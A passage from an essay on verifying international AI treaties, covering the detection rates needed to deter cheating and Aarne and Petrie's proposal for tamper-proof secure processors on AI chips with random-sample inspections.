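| What successful cheating brings | Detection needed if it costs the cheat 5 | Detection needed if it costs the cheat 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A modest lead, worth 10 | 40% | 10% |
| Dominance worth 100, but with a 20% chance of a disaster costing 100 | 86% | 51% |
| Dominance worth 100, with no danger | 91% | 64% |

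Much of the disagreement about treaties is over which row is correct. Abiri's claim that leads don't last fits the top row, where even mediocre inspections could be enough. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a decisive lead fits one of the lower two, where inspections would have to be excellent or the penalty severe. A government that fears AI is easier to restrain, but with these numbers, the temptation disappears only when the chance of disaster reaches 48%.

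Detection also has to come before the cheater has won. The IAEA's goal of detection within about a month might be fast enough for AI, but the five years that scientists took to expose the illegal CFC-11 would be too long. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which could lead one side to abandon an agreement that the other was keeping.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing a secure processor into a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip to make cheating more likely to be detected. The processor could check the chip's work and block any that broke an agreed rule. Using a simple model in which states have only two choices, they conclude that an agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions. Every side would have to be able to trust the devices, which would need to be protected against sabotage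 and installed on all relevant chips. Governments would also have to register or control powerful chips without the devices, and be willing to retaliate when they caught a state cheating.

The two countries could build these devices without trusting each other. Each could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both an incentive to make them hard to open. Or every chip could carry two security processors, one from each country, and lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie hope that duplication would raise the cost of security only from about 5% of a chip's price to 10%.

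They would also have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 10,000 compromised devices, which would be enough for a frontier training run of less than a year, the chance would exceed 99.99%, assuming that inspectors can recognise a compromised device. But stealing a powerful model from the system might take only one such device, and the sample would have a 0.1% chance of including it. The checks are much better suited to preventing a secret training run than to preventing the theft of a finished model.
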